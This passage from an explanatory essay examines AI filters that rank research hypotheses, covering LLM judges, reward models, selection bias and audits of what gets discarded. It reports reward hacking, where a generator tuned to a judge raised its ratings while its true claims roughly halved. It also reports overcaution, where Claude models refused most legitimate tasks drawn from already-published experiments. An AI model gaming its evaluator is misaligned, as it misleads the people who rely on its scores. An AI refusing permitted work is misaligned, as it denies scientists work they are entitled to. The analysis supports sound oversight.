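Asking a judge which of two hypotheses is better avoids the bunching. The table shows accuracy on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. The last two rows show reward models that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings, each tested on its own field.

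| Pairwise accuracy (%) | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, separate scores | 30 | 36 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct comparison | 53 | 58 | 60 |
| DeepSeek R1, separate scores | 41 | 40 | 48 |
| DeepSeek R1, direct comparison | 55 | 56 | 60 |
| o4-mini Deep Research, separate scores | 43 | 41 | 55 |
| o4-mini Deep Research, direct comparison | 61 | 59 | 61 |
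| Trained reward model, biology | 69 | 62 | 67 |
| Trained reward model, social science | 64 | 62 | 67 |

A judge that gives both hypotheses the same score picks no winner, which probably explains the results well below 50%. Direct comparison did better for every judge and every criterion, which supports using matches in systems such as Co-Scientist. But the judges' choices were unstable when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning. The judges were models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

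### What training on the ratings adds

Bao and colleagues trained the reward models from Qwen3-14B, an openly available language model, using the Bradley–Terry method with an added term for how far apart the two ratings were. Each scientist's ranking of five hypotheses gives ten pairs, but the team used only the four pairs of adjacent hypotheses. When trained on all ten, the model was about 90% accurate on the training pairs and less than 60% accurate on new ones, so it had mostly memorised the answers.

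For a human benchmark, the team used 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences. They took pairs of papers that one reviewer had scored differently and checked whether another reviewer's scores put them in the same order. The reviewers agreed 61% of the time, and the trained models in the table all did slightly better.

That doesn't make the reward models better judges than people, because the conference reviewers were scoring complete papers, many of them in computing, while the models predicted how scientists would rate short hypotheses about their own work. The comparison with other automated judges is more direct. In biology, the trained models beat the best direct comparison by 8 points on novelty, 3 on feasibility and 6 on probability, although the untrained judge's figures cover all fields.

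### What the scientists favoured

A reward model trained on these ratings also learns the raters' preferences. When a scientist rated a hypothesis one point more probable than her average, her willingness to adopt it rose by 0.31 points. An extra point for feasibility added 0.13 points, and an extra point for novelty added 0.12. Probability mattered more in biology and medicine than in social science, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the high cost of failed experiments.

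Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated these hypotheses as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and the preference remained after the analysis controlled for all three ratings. This could be favouritism, but the scientists' own hypotheses came from papers they had already finished, so they had seen evidence for them and had some reason to trust similar ones.

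Either way, a filter trained on these ratings would tend to shortlist probable hypotheses close to existing work. The hypothesis that could stop kidney disease, but has only a 5% chance of being true, would rank low. The survey didn't ask how much good a hypothesis would do if true, so the ratings include no separate score that could raise its rank.

Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to adopt the hypotheses, especially in social science, although both groups rated the hypotheses' quality about the same. A laboratory that trains its filter on professors' adoption ratings could therefore get a different shortlist from one that uses postdocs' ratings.

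### The hypotheses that machines rarely propose

A null hypothesis here is a claim that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Bao and colleagues found that human authors seldom propose one as their main hypothesis, and that every language model they tested, including those that search the web, did so even less often. Journals publish few negative results, so the models were trained on few examples.

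No filter can correct this, because it can only rank what the generator proposes. For example, the 10,000 hypotheses may not include the possibility that a drug many kidney patients take does nothing for them, even though confirming it would spare them side effects and expense. A perfect match with the experts' ratings would not reveal that this hypothesis was missing.

The team also analysed about 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with no null claim had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing fits the idea that AI discourages negative findings, but it can't establish the cause because many other things changed in research after the pandemic.

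### Proposals compared with what a field did next

Researchers can look at what experts chose to work on instead of asking them for ratings. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025, then compared more than 90,000 machine-written proposals with papers published in those fields between January and August 2026.

A language model summarised each document under five headings, including the problem, the proposed approach and the research plan. Another model checked which parts matched. Researchers in the same field write different papers, so the team measured how well the 2026 papers matched one another and called this the human level. On average, the proposals reached about 26% of that level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas.

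Agents found the field's problems more often than its solutions. In machine learning systems, for example, proposals from Llama 4 Scout with assigned topics matched the problem of 10% of the human papers but the approach of fewer than 1%. The human levels were 28% for problems and 4% for approaches. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals did little to close the gap.

Matching what a field does next is a doubtful measure of a proposal's quality, though. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but human reviewers rated its proposals lowest. A proposal that matches no human idea might also be a good one that researchers have missed.

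Zhong and colleagues tested that possibility by asking 11 reviewers to assess 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers, without telling them which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. Proposals with no human counterpart scored 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for those with one. The team concludes that the unmatched proposals are mostly weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities.

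This conclusion may be right, but the evidence for it is limited. Reviewers identified the AI proposals as machine-written 86% of the time, so prejudice could explain part of the difference. The reviewers also have much the same training as the people whose papers set the standard, and members of a field would tend to give low ratings to ideas that the field overlooks. Somebody has to carry out the ideas to find out whether the reviewers are wrong.

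### From promising idea to finished project

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested 43 research ideas about how to prompt language models. Human experts had written 19 of them, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Other experts had rated the written proposals in an earlier study. The team randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Fifty-eight reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, then scored the results.

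| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored better than the human ideas on every measure before the experiments, but worse on every measure afterwards. With only 43 ideas, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is statistically significant on all four measures.

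The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, many reviewers judged ideas on the assumption that they would work. Afterwards, they could see whether the ideas had worked, and they noticed problems such as high computing costs or missing comparisons with existing methods. Some AI ideas could not be carried out as written, including one that relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Six ideas called for studies with human raters. The researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money, but the result held when those six were excluded.

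For a filter, the average drop matters less than whether the best-rated ideas stayed on top, and Si and colleagues found little sign that they did. The correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so ideas rated more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting later. A filter that perfectly reproduced the first ratings would have been almost no help in choosing among these ideas.

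The samples are small, so for the 24 AI ideas, the true correlation between overall scores could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. The later scores are also reviewers' opinions, although these reviewers had seen the results. Findings on ideas about prompting may not hold for hypotheses about kidneys.

### Predicting which method will win

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, checked predictions against measured results instead of reviewers' scores. They took pairs of methods that a published AI paper had compared on the same benchmarks (standard tests), removed the results and asked a language model which method had won on more benchmarks. At least one method in each test pair was newer than the model's training data.

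GPT-4.1 was right on about 52% of the 1,585 test pairs. It reached 77% after being trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool that found and summarised related papers. As in the tests of Scientific Judge, an answer counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the pair was swapped, so 52% may be somewhat better than guessing.

Twenty-five researchers judged 45 of the pairs, with five specialists on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. The trained system was right on 29 (64.4%), but the difference could still be luck. The human score rose to 60% when the team counted only the best specialist on each topic, whom it picked after seeing the results.

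Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system relied on superficial signs of quality. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing method didn't lead the system to choose it. The system somewhat favoured complex and specialised methods, but it still did better than chance on pairs where the simpler method had won. These checks resemble the swap that could expose a faulty filter in the kidney laboratory, and they are fairly easy to run.

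Published papers are an easier test than new ideas because researchers tend to publish methods that worked. The team therefore tested the system on 33 comparisons from then-unpublished projects that researchers had carried out for Si and colleagues. It was right on 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports similar success on published leaderboards, where small trained models matched or beat much larger ones. It acknowledges that its experiments cannot yet show how much such a model would help with shortlisting.

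### Rankings against laboratory measurements

Experiments on cells or chemicals are slower and messier than computer experiments. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on laboratory results. They built 100 public tasks from 85 papers in Nature Portfolio journals and 16 private tasks from unpublished experiments. In a typical task, an agent had to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction, which differed only in one additive, by how much product each would yield. It had eight hours, a graphics processor and web access, but the rules forbade looking up the answer.

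The team ran 12 models in 13 configurations and scored them by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random rankings average 0. Average scores on the public tasks ranged from 0.23 to 0.48. If the measurements follow a bell curve, these scores mean about 58% to 66% of pairs were in the right order. On the unpublished experiments, whose results no agent could have found or remembered, 12 of the 13 configurations did significantly better than chance.

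The choice of tasks partly explains these agents' modest scores. The team avoided simple trends, such as a yield that rises steadily with concentration, and selected public tasks partly by how difficult GPT-6 Astra found them. A laboratory's own list might contain easier choices. Old technology doesn't explain the scores, because the agents included some of the strongest models of September 2026. We can't tell from the scores whether a chemist would have done better.

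More computation didn't help much. GPT-6 Astra took almost five times as long at its highest effort setting as at its medium one but didn't score any better. Agents often ran detailed simulations of a quantity that was easy to calculate but didn't determine the result, much as a filter can use a convenient score in place of the real aim.

Tu and colleagues also found that the agents' rankings correlated more strongly with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). The agents seem to share rules of thumb, such as assuming that more of a certain property is always better. Agreement among several AI judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

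Shared errors limit how much pooling the agents' rankings can help. As a rough calculation, suppose each agent correlates 0.33 with the measurements. If their errors were independent, any two agents would correlate only about 0.11 with each other, and averaging enough of them would give a nearly perfect ranking. If any two agents instead correlate 0.52 with each other, the average would correlate at most about 0.46 with the measurements, however many agents were included.

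In these tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused to complete most of their runs on safety grounds, mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine. Nearly all of these tasks came from experiments that leading journals had already published. A filter built on such a model might discard legitimate hypotheses because of a safety rule that its users didn't write.

A cheaper test is to check what a hypothesis implies. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) took mechanisms from published papers and used them to generate results for the conditions recorded in real datasets. AI agents saw some of these results and wrote hypotheses to explain them. A separate model then read each hypothesis, without the data, and worked out whether it implied a rise, a fall or no change under conditions the agents had not seen. The agents' hypotheses fell well short of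 the true mechanisms. Such a test can't replace a laboratory, because a formula produced the results, but it scores a hypothesis without relying on anyone's opinion of it. The kidney laboratory could do something similar by holding back part of its patient records.

### When the experts themselves disagree

Conference reviewers agreed with each other 61% of the time, which limits how well any judge can match them. Applying the calculation used for the Novartis chemists, a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with an individual reviewer at most about 73% of the time. If biologists agree about novelty no more often than those reviewers did, the reward model's 69% is already close to the limit, and further training would mostly teach it individual quirks.

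Wen and colleagues report a higher figure for their specialists, who agreed with the majority of their group of five 75.1% of the time. But that majority includes each specialist's own vote, so even five people voting by coin toss would agree with their majority about 69% of the time.

When a study uses only a few experts, the choice of experts can determine which automated judge appears accurate. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *DN-Hypo-Pipeline*, compared several language models with three human experts. Most of the models closely matched two of the experts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched only the third. The team then built algorithms from the two highest-scoring hypotheses, and both beat the original paper's baseline. They built none from low-scoring hypotheses, so we can't tell whether the ranking contributed to this result.

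A filter can also disagree with experts because it is better than they are. Suppose an expert and a filter each predict which of two hypotheses will succeed. The expert is right for 55% of pairs and the filter for 65%, and their errors are independent. They will agree when both are right (0.55 × 0.65) or both are wrong (0.45 × 0.35), which is 51.5% of the time. Anyone who graded the filter by its agreement with the expert would think it was guessing. A filter that copied the expert would score 100% but find fewer of the hypotheses that work.

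Low agreement with the expert doesn't prove that a filter has insight the expert lacks, since a filter that guessed at random would agree with the expert 50% of the time. Only test results can distinguish a filter with insight from one that guesses. The laboratory would need about 85 pairs of hypotheses with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a filter that is right 65% of the time from random guessing, at the usual 5% significance level. If no hypothesis appears in more than one pair, that means 170 tests, or 34 rounds of five tests each. Because so many tests are needed, expert ratings remain the usual standard even though they may predict success poorly. For the same reason, it makes sense for laboratories with similar filters to pool their results, including the failures.

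Experts sometimes disagree because their values differ, not because one of them is wrong. Two kidney specialists may agree that a drug has a 5% chance of stopping a disease but disagree about whether it is worth testing, because one cares more about patients who have no other treatment. No test result can settle that disagreement, so the part of the score that reflects values should be judged by how well it matches the views of the people whose values the filter is meant to apply.

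## What is lost when the filter does most of the discarding?

The kidney laboratory's filter keeps one hypothesis in 200, which is a large share by the standards of drug discovery. Docking programs estimate how well each molecule in a huge library would fit a target protein. According to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, researchers typically look at only the top 0.01% or 0.001% of the results. A filter this strict can lose most of the good candidates without anyone noticing.

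### What a weak score costs

Suppose that the true worth of the 10,000 hypotheses and their scores are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and rise together in a straight line, with a correlation of 0.35. Let both be in standard deviations above the average hypothesis. The quality of the shortlist then follows in three steps:

1. The shortlist is the top 0.5% of scores, which on a bell curve means every score above 2.58.
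2. Scores above 2.58 average 2.89. This is the height of the curve at the cut-off (0.01446) divided by the share of hypotheses above it (0.005).
3. The expected worth of a hypothesis is 0.35 times its score, so the 50 have an average worth of 0.35 × 2.89, or about 1.0. With a perfect filter it would be 2.9.

The best of 10,000 hypotheses is typically 3.85 standard deviations above average in worth. Its expected score is 0.35 × 3.85 = 1.35, well short of the 2.58 it needs. Scores vary around their expected value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.35²), or 0.94, so the best hypothesis has to beat its expected score by 1.31 of these standard deviations, which happens about one time in ten.

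| Correlation between score and worth | Average worth of the 50 | Chance that the best hypothesis is among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.35 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 23% |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 56% |
| 1 (perfect filter) | 2.9 | 100% |

At 0.35, only two or three of the 50 best hypotheses reach the shortlist. That is about ten times as many as random selection would include, but the filter still discards 95% of the best hypotheses.

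The figure of 0.35 is borrowed from Bao and colleagues. It is the highest correlation they found between automated judges' ratings and scientists' ratings, so it measures agreement with experts and doesn't directly measure truth. The real link between a filter's scores and the worth of kidney hypotheses could be stronger or weaker.

A filter may be worse at choosing among hypotheses about the same question than its overall agreement with reference judgements suggests. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, because some prompts got good answers from every model and others got poor ones. Choosing the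 top-scoring answer to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

The kidney hypotheses all answer the same question, so the laboratory needs to know the correlation within that question. If that correlation is 0.27, the average worth of the hypotheses on its shortlist would be 0.8, and the best hypothesis would make the shortlist about 6% of the time.

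Ties caused part of the trouble. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and two-thirds of the pairs tied. When Landesberg asked it directly which of two answers was better, the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The 7,000 pairs in this test included some very easy ones, and the advantage was less reliable in stricter tests with four answers. Direct comparison is still a fairly easy improvement to make, since it requires only computing time.

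Reading more hypotheses would reduce the loss, but the staff would have to read about 890 to have an even chance of seeing the best one. At three minutes each, that would take 44 hours instead of two and a half.

Improving the score helps far more than generating more hypotheses. If the correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.45, the average worth of the shortlist would rise from 1.0 to 1.3. To match that with the old score, the laboratory would have to generate about 190,000 hypotheses instead of 10,000. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) uses decision theory to try to explain a similar puzzle in the drug industry, where the cost of each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010 despite huge gains in science and technology. However, the laboratory would have to test hypotheses to find out whether the correlation had risen, and it can run only five tests.

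A weak filter is still much better than none. In *DrugGym*, which simulates drug discovery programmes, those with a budget of 200 molecules succeeded 7% of the time without a scoring model and 73% of the time when a noisy model scored 20 molecules for each one made.

### Why the winners disappoint

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe how people who pick the option with the highest estimate tend to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average, because they tend to pick an option that was overestimated.

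Suppose three options are all worth 0 and each estimate of their worth has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate will fall short of that estimate by 0.85 on average. With 10,000 options, the average shortfall would be about 3.9.

Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in their original simulation, which raises the average shortfall from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. In that case the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, though it is still too high on average.

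Companies that run many online experiments have the same problem. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experiments a company selects for launch often have inflated effect estimates. In the kidney laboratory, the shortlisted hypotheses have an average score of 2.9 and an average worth of 1.0. A director who promised a funder results in line with the scores would be promising almost three times what the hypotheses are worth.

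The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average. If *V* is the variance of true worth and *N* is the variance of the error in an estimate, the right multiplier is:

*V* / (*V* + *N*)

Shrinking equally noisy estimates lowers expectations but leaves the order unchanged. When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinking can also change the order. Suppose *V* is 1. A hypothesis about an unfamiliar mechanism has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 3, so it shrinks to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. A hypothesis about a familiar mechanism has an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.5, so it shrinks to 1.5 × 0.67 = 1.0 and now ranks higher.

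That is the correct choice if the laboratory wants the highest expected worth from its next test. But estimates are likely to be noisiest for unfamiliar ideas, so shrinkage will tend to fill the shortlist with familiar ones. Shrinkage also requires knowing *N*, which again takes test results. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants. Choosing the best option and estimating how good the chosen option will be are separate aims, and a method that works well for one may not be the best for the other.

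### When the generator is tuned to the judge

Hypotheses selected from a fixed list tend to be worse than their scores suggest, but in the bell-curve model a higher score still means a better hypothesis on average. This can stop being true when selection is very strong or when the generator changes in response to the scores.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then used the small models to select text. In one method, best-of-*n*, a language model writes *n* answers and the small model keeps the one it scores highest. As selection pressure increased, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

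For best-of-*n*, they found that the gold score closely followed this formula:

gold score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the output from what the language model would normally write. For large *n* it is close to √(ln *n* − 1), which is about 2.9 when *n* is 10,000. The constant *α* reflects how much the small model gets right, and *β* reflects how quickly its errors take over. The gold score peaks when *d* reaches *α*/(2*β*) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

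Because *d* grows so slowly with *n*, the decline sets in slowly as the list gets longer. Raising *d* from 2 to 4 requires going from about 150 answers to 24 million. Training the language model on the small model's scores can move its output much further from the original.

Gao and colleagues also proved that if a judge's errors were independent of true quality and followed a bell curve, the expected gold score would always rise with the judge's score. A decline in the gold score must therefore come from another kind of error. A judge might, for example, score confident descriptions of mechanisms slightly too high. This would hardly matter among ordinary hypotheses, but a generator trained on the judge's scores could learn to produce little besides such descriptions.

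Among the small models, larger ones did better, as did those trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, models of every size did little better than chance.

Evidence from docking suggests that a long list isn't the main danger. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a screen of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. Molecules from the larger screen scored better and were more potent in laboratory tests, although the researchers tested only 34 from the smaller screen. *G protein-coupled receptors* reviews an earlier screen of 138 million molecules, in which the share of molecules that worked fell almost steadily as the scores got worse.

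Those libraries consist of molecules that chemists know how to make, and nobody had adjusted them to suit the scoring program. King counts it as an advantage of science that nature is "honest", meaning that it isn't trying to mislead the experimenter. A generator trained on a judge's verdicts can mislead the judge without any intent to, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including outputs that the judge rates too highly by mistake.

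Yang and Shi (2026) tested this in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, using hypotheses that a program could check exactly. The hypotheses concerned two public databases of how thousands of neural-network designs and settings perform. A typical hypothesis was that one change to a network helps more when another component is present.

An AI optimiser repeatedly rewrote the generator's instructions and procedure to raise a judge's ratings for novelty and quality, which together could reach 20 points. It used one generator and one database, and the team then applied the tuned procedure to the others. The table compares the tuned procedure with simply asking for ten hypotheses, for the five cases where the judge rated both.

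| Generator and database | Judge's rating, untuned | Judge's rating, tuned | True claims, untuned | True claims, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, network designs | 8.25 | 8.88 | 87% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra, network designs | 8.04 | 8.63 | 69% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, training settings | 8.12 | 9.17 | 82% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, training settings | 8.17 | 9.96 | 90% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra, training settings | 8.33 | 8.63 | 89% | 35% |

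The ratings rose by less than two points, while the share of true claims fell by roughly half to two-thirds. The new instructions banned two kinds of claim as obvious to experts, and these were the kinds most often true. This was a single run of the optimiser, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. The untuned percentages are also far higher than a laboratory could hope for, because strong models may already know a good deal about public databases.

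Other fields have had similar trouble. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites 47 contract-analysis tasks on which exploiting the judge gave a 100% pass rate, compared with 68.1% for a clean baseline. It also warns against combining such results into one universal law, because the studies measure different things.

A more accurate judge may not solve the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes judges that reason before they answer and do better on validation tests, but their advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once a model trains against them. Retraining the judge on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last, and the laboratory must pay for new feedback each time.

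A second judge that plays no part in tuning the generator can help. Yang and Shi gave the tuned claims to a new judge, GPT-6 Astra, which rated them higher for novelty, as the first judge had, but lower for quality. The total score barely changed, so most of the apparent improvement disappeared, but the scores didn't show how many claims had become false.

They recommend checking a sample that can be verified and reporting its accuracy beside the judge's score. The kidney laboratory could pick out hypotheses that its existing patient records can largely settle and track what share hold up each time it adjusts the generator. If the judge's scores rise while this share falls, the laboratory should return to the generator's earlier version. The check takes some analysis time, and it may miss a decline among hypotheses that the records can't test.

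### Rejections that leave no record

Testing eventually exposes the hypotheses that a filter wrongly accepts, but nobody tests the ones it discards, so its wrong rejections go undetected. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. A standard example is a judge who refuses bail and so never learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial.

The missing results matter even more if the laboratory retrains its filter on its own experiments. Suppose the first version gives low scores to explanations involving the immune system, so the laboratory tests none of them. The next version then learns from a record in which every success came from other kinds of explanation. Even a system like Robin, which revises its hypotheses after each experiment, gets results only for the candidates that someone tested.

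Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, describe such a loop in policing. Police discover more crime where they patrol more. A program that learns from discovered crime then sends more patrols to the same places. In simulations, this pattern kept reinforcing itself even when the algorithm itself looked fair.

The direct remedy is to test a random sample of the discarded hypotheses. If a share *g* of them is good, the chance that *n* random tests all miss is (1 − *g*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, so:

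*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *g*)

If 1% of the discards are good, the laboratory must test 299 discards. If 0.1% are good, it must test 2,995. Drawing without repeats from a list of only 9,950 lowers these numbers to roughly 290 and 2,600. At five tests a round, 299 tests would take 60 rounds and use the entire budget to find one good hypothesis. But if 1% of the discards are good, the filter has discarded about 100 good hypotheses.

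A smaller audit can only rule out a very bad filter. Suppose the laboratory uses one test in each round on a randomly chosen discard and finds no good hypotheses in 20 rounds. It can then be 95% confident only that fewer than 14% of the discards are good, which it probably already believed before the audit.

Reading discards takes much less work than testing them. If the staff gave the last five places on the shortlist to random discards, the average worth of the 50 would fall from 1.01 to 0.92 in the bell-curve model. These places would check the filter and would rarely contain a discovery. Even if 1% of the discards are good, the chance that five of them include a good one is about 5%. But readers may notice a pattern, such as several sensible hypotheses that all lost points for the same trivial reason. Readers can also be wrong, so reading is better at revealing obvious faults in the filter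 than at measuring how much it loses.

The staff can also check the filter by planting hypotheses known to be good, such as findings that colleagues have confirmed but not yet published. They should look at where these rank, not just whether they reach the shortlist. With a correlation of 0.35, a hypothesis as good as the true top 50 would typically rank about 1,560th, so most of them would miss the shortlist even if the filter worked as well as expected. If they ranked around 5,000th, the filter would be no better than chance. The weakness of this method is that confirmed findings may be more conventional than the ideas the laboratory most fears losing.

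A laboratory can also test every hypothesis in one set and use the results to check what a filter would have missed. The robot scientist Eve, a successor to Adam, screened all 14,400 compounds in a library against an enzyme from several parasites. The team then used the results to simulate screening only the compounds that Eve's model selected. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* calculates the benefit as the money saved on unscreened compounds, minus the cost of missed hits and extra learning cycles. The team could count the missed hits only because it had already tested every compound. The kidney laboratory might manage this with a few hundred hypotheses that share a cheap cell test, though the result might not carry over to its other hypotheses.

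Another option, which needs no experiments, is to run a second, differently built filter and read the hypotheses that it ranks high but the first one discards. This will not find errors that both filters make. Such errors are probably common, because Tu and colleagues found that AI agents agreed more with one another than with laboratory measurements.

### Fifty versions of the same idea

So far, each hypothesis has counted separately. In practice, the 50 highest-scoring hypotheses may all be variations on one mechanism, and if that mechanism is wrong, all five tests will fail.

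The generator may cause much of this. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models from four companies the text of 102 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses extending each one. Hypotheses from different companies' models were almost as similar in meaning as repeated answers from the same model (similarity scores of 0.64 and 0.72, respectively, in materials science).

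The team also estimated how many distinct ideas the answers contained. In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. In biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

Hypotheses that extend the same paper will naturally have a lot in common, so some similarity is not a flaw. But adding models increases variety only slightly, so the laboratory can't rely on buying from more suppliers to get it. Bisht and colleagues suspect that the training that makes models agreeable to human raters also pushes them towards consensus.

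A diversity quota limits how many places similar candidates can take. Chemists who use docking already do this. In *Docking for EP4R antagonists active against inflammatory pain*, researchers screened about 400 million molecules and grouped the best 300,000 by structure. They kept only the top-scoring molecule in each of 56,002 groups, then removed those that resembled 706 known compounds. Finally, they inspected the best 10,000 by eye for faults the scoring program can miss.

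*Virtual fragment screening for DNA repair inhibitors in vast chemical space* describes a stricter rule, which excluded every molecule with a structure that the researchers already expected to bind to their target. Many top-scoring molecules had this structure, but the researchers wanted to find new types. They eventually chose 29 molecules to test from 500 groups of similar ones.

Both rules deliberately remove candidates that would probably work. That makes sense if the laboratory would learn little from near-copies, but a group that wants a drug as soon as possible might prefer the familiar structure. Somebody also has to decide what counts as similar. Two kidney hypotheses may involve the same protein but opposite effects, and a program that compares wording could easily group them together.

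### Places for long shots

Even a varied shortlist can contain only hypotheses that are likely to be true. The laboratory could reserve some places for hypotheses that are unlikely but would be very valuable if true. These would have to meet a low probability threshold and every safety constraint, and would then be ranked by benefit alone. For example, the laboratory might fill 40 places by expected benefit, 5 with these unlikely hypotheses, and the last 5 with hypotheses picked at random from those the filter discarded.

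Reserving reading places for long shots is no use if none of them is ever tested. If the laboratory gives one of its five tests in each round to a long shot with an independent 5% chance of being true, it will need 14 rounds to have a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. Anyone who judges the policy after three or four rounds will probably see only failures and be tempted to cancel it, so the staff should agree in advance how long to continue.

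A separate experiment by Yang and Shi suggests that a bolder selection needn't contain more false claims. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 30 claims about network designs and then kept 10, preferring those it thought at least 55% likely but expected other models to rate below 50%. Compared with simply asking for ten claims, the share of true claims rose slightly, from 79% to 83%, and the number of true claims that a panel of other models had doubted rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per run.

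The result comes from one generator and one database. A few recurring claims produced most of the advantage, and the claims Sonnet kept weren't the ones it rated likely when asked separately. Still, choosing the ten claims most likely to be true from the same kind of list gave no such advantage, which is a good reason to try different selection rules before relying on the obvious one.

### Values that change after the filter is built

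Scientists often discover what they care about by seeing results. Suppose the kidney laboratory's first successful drug slows the disease in a small trial, but half the patients stop taking it because it makes them sick. The staff now care much more about side effects than they did when they wrote the criteria. A fixed filter will keep applying the old weights, so each new shortlist will reflect what the laboratory wanted before the trial.

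Bisht and colleagues argue that this is normal in science. Their example is the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid in a battery. Researchers want a material that conducts ions well, remains stable against the electrodes and is practical to manufacture, but the importance they give to each property changes over weeks or months. A system that optimizes for one fixed score might discard a surprising result that should have led researchers to change the score.

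One remedy is to revise the criteria regularly, perhaps every ten rounds, and after any result that surprises the staff. To find out whether their values have shifted, they could compare 50 old pairs of hypotheses again without seeing their earlier answers. Some answers will change even if their values haven't. Judging by their consistency on repeated pairs, the Novartis chemists reversed about one choice in five, so 10 reversals out of 50 would mean little, but 20 would suggest that the filter is out of date.

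The new criteria should be applied to hypotheses already discarded as well as to new ones. A drug with few side effects and a modest benefit may have ranked 3,000th under the old weights but belong on the shortlist now. Rescoring takes little work if the laboratory has kept all 10,000 hypotheses with separate scores for probability, benefit and safety. If it kept only a combined score, or only the shortlist, it will have to start again.

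Frequent revision of the criteria takes up the staff's time and makes results from different rounds harder to compare. It also lets people adjust the criteria until a favourite hypothesis reaches the top. Bisht and colleagues propose that AI systems should have to enter their hypotheses in a public register before testing them, partly to prevent researchers from reporting only the successes. The laboratory could likewise record its new weights and the reason for them before anyone sees the resulting ranking.

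## Does the person who chooses from the shortlist still decide?

The director of the kidney laboratory receives 50 hypotheses from the filter and chooses 5 to test. Nobody runs a test without her approval, so she has final authority. But if she always approves the top five, a short program could take her place and the laboratory would test the same hypotheses.

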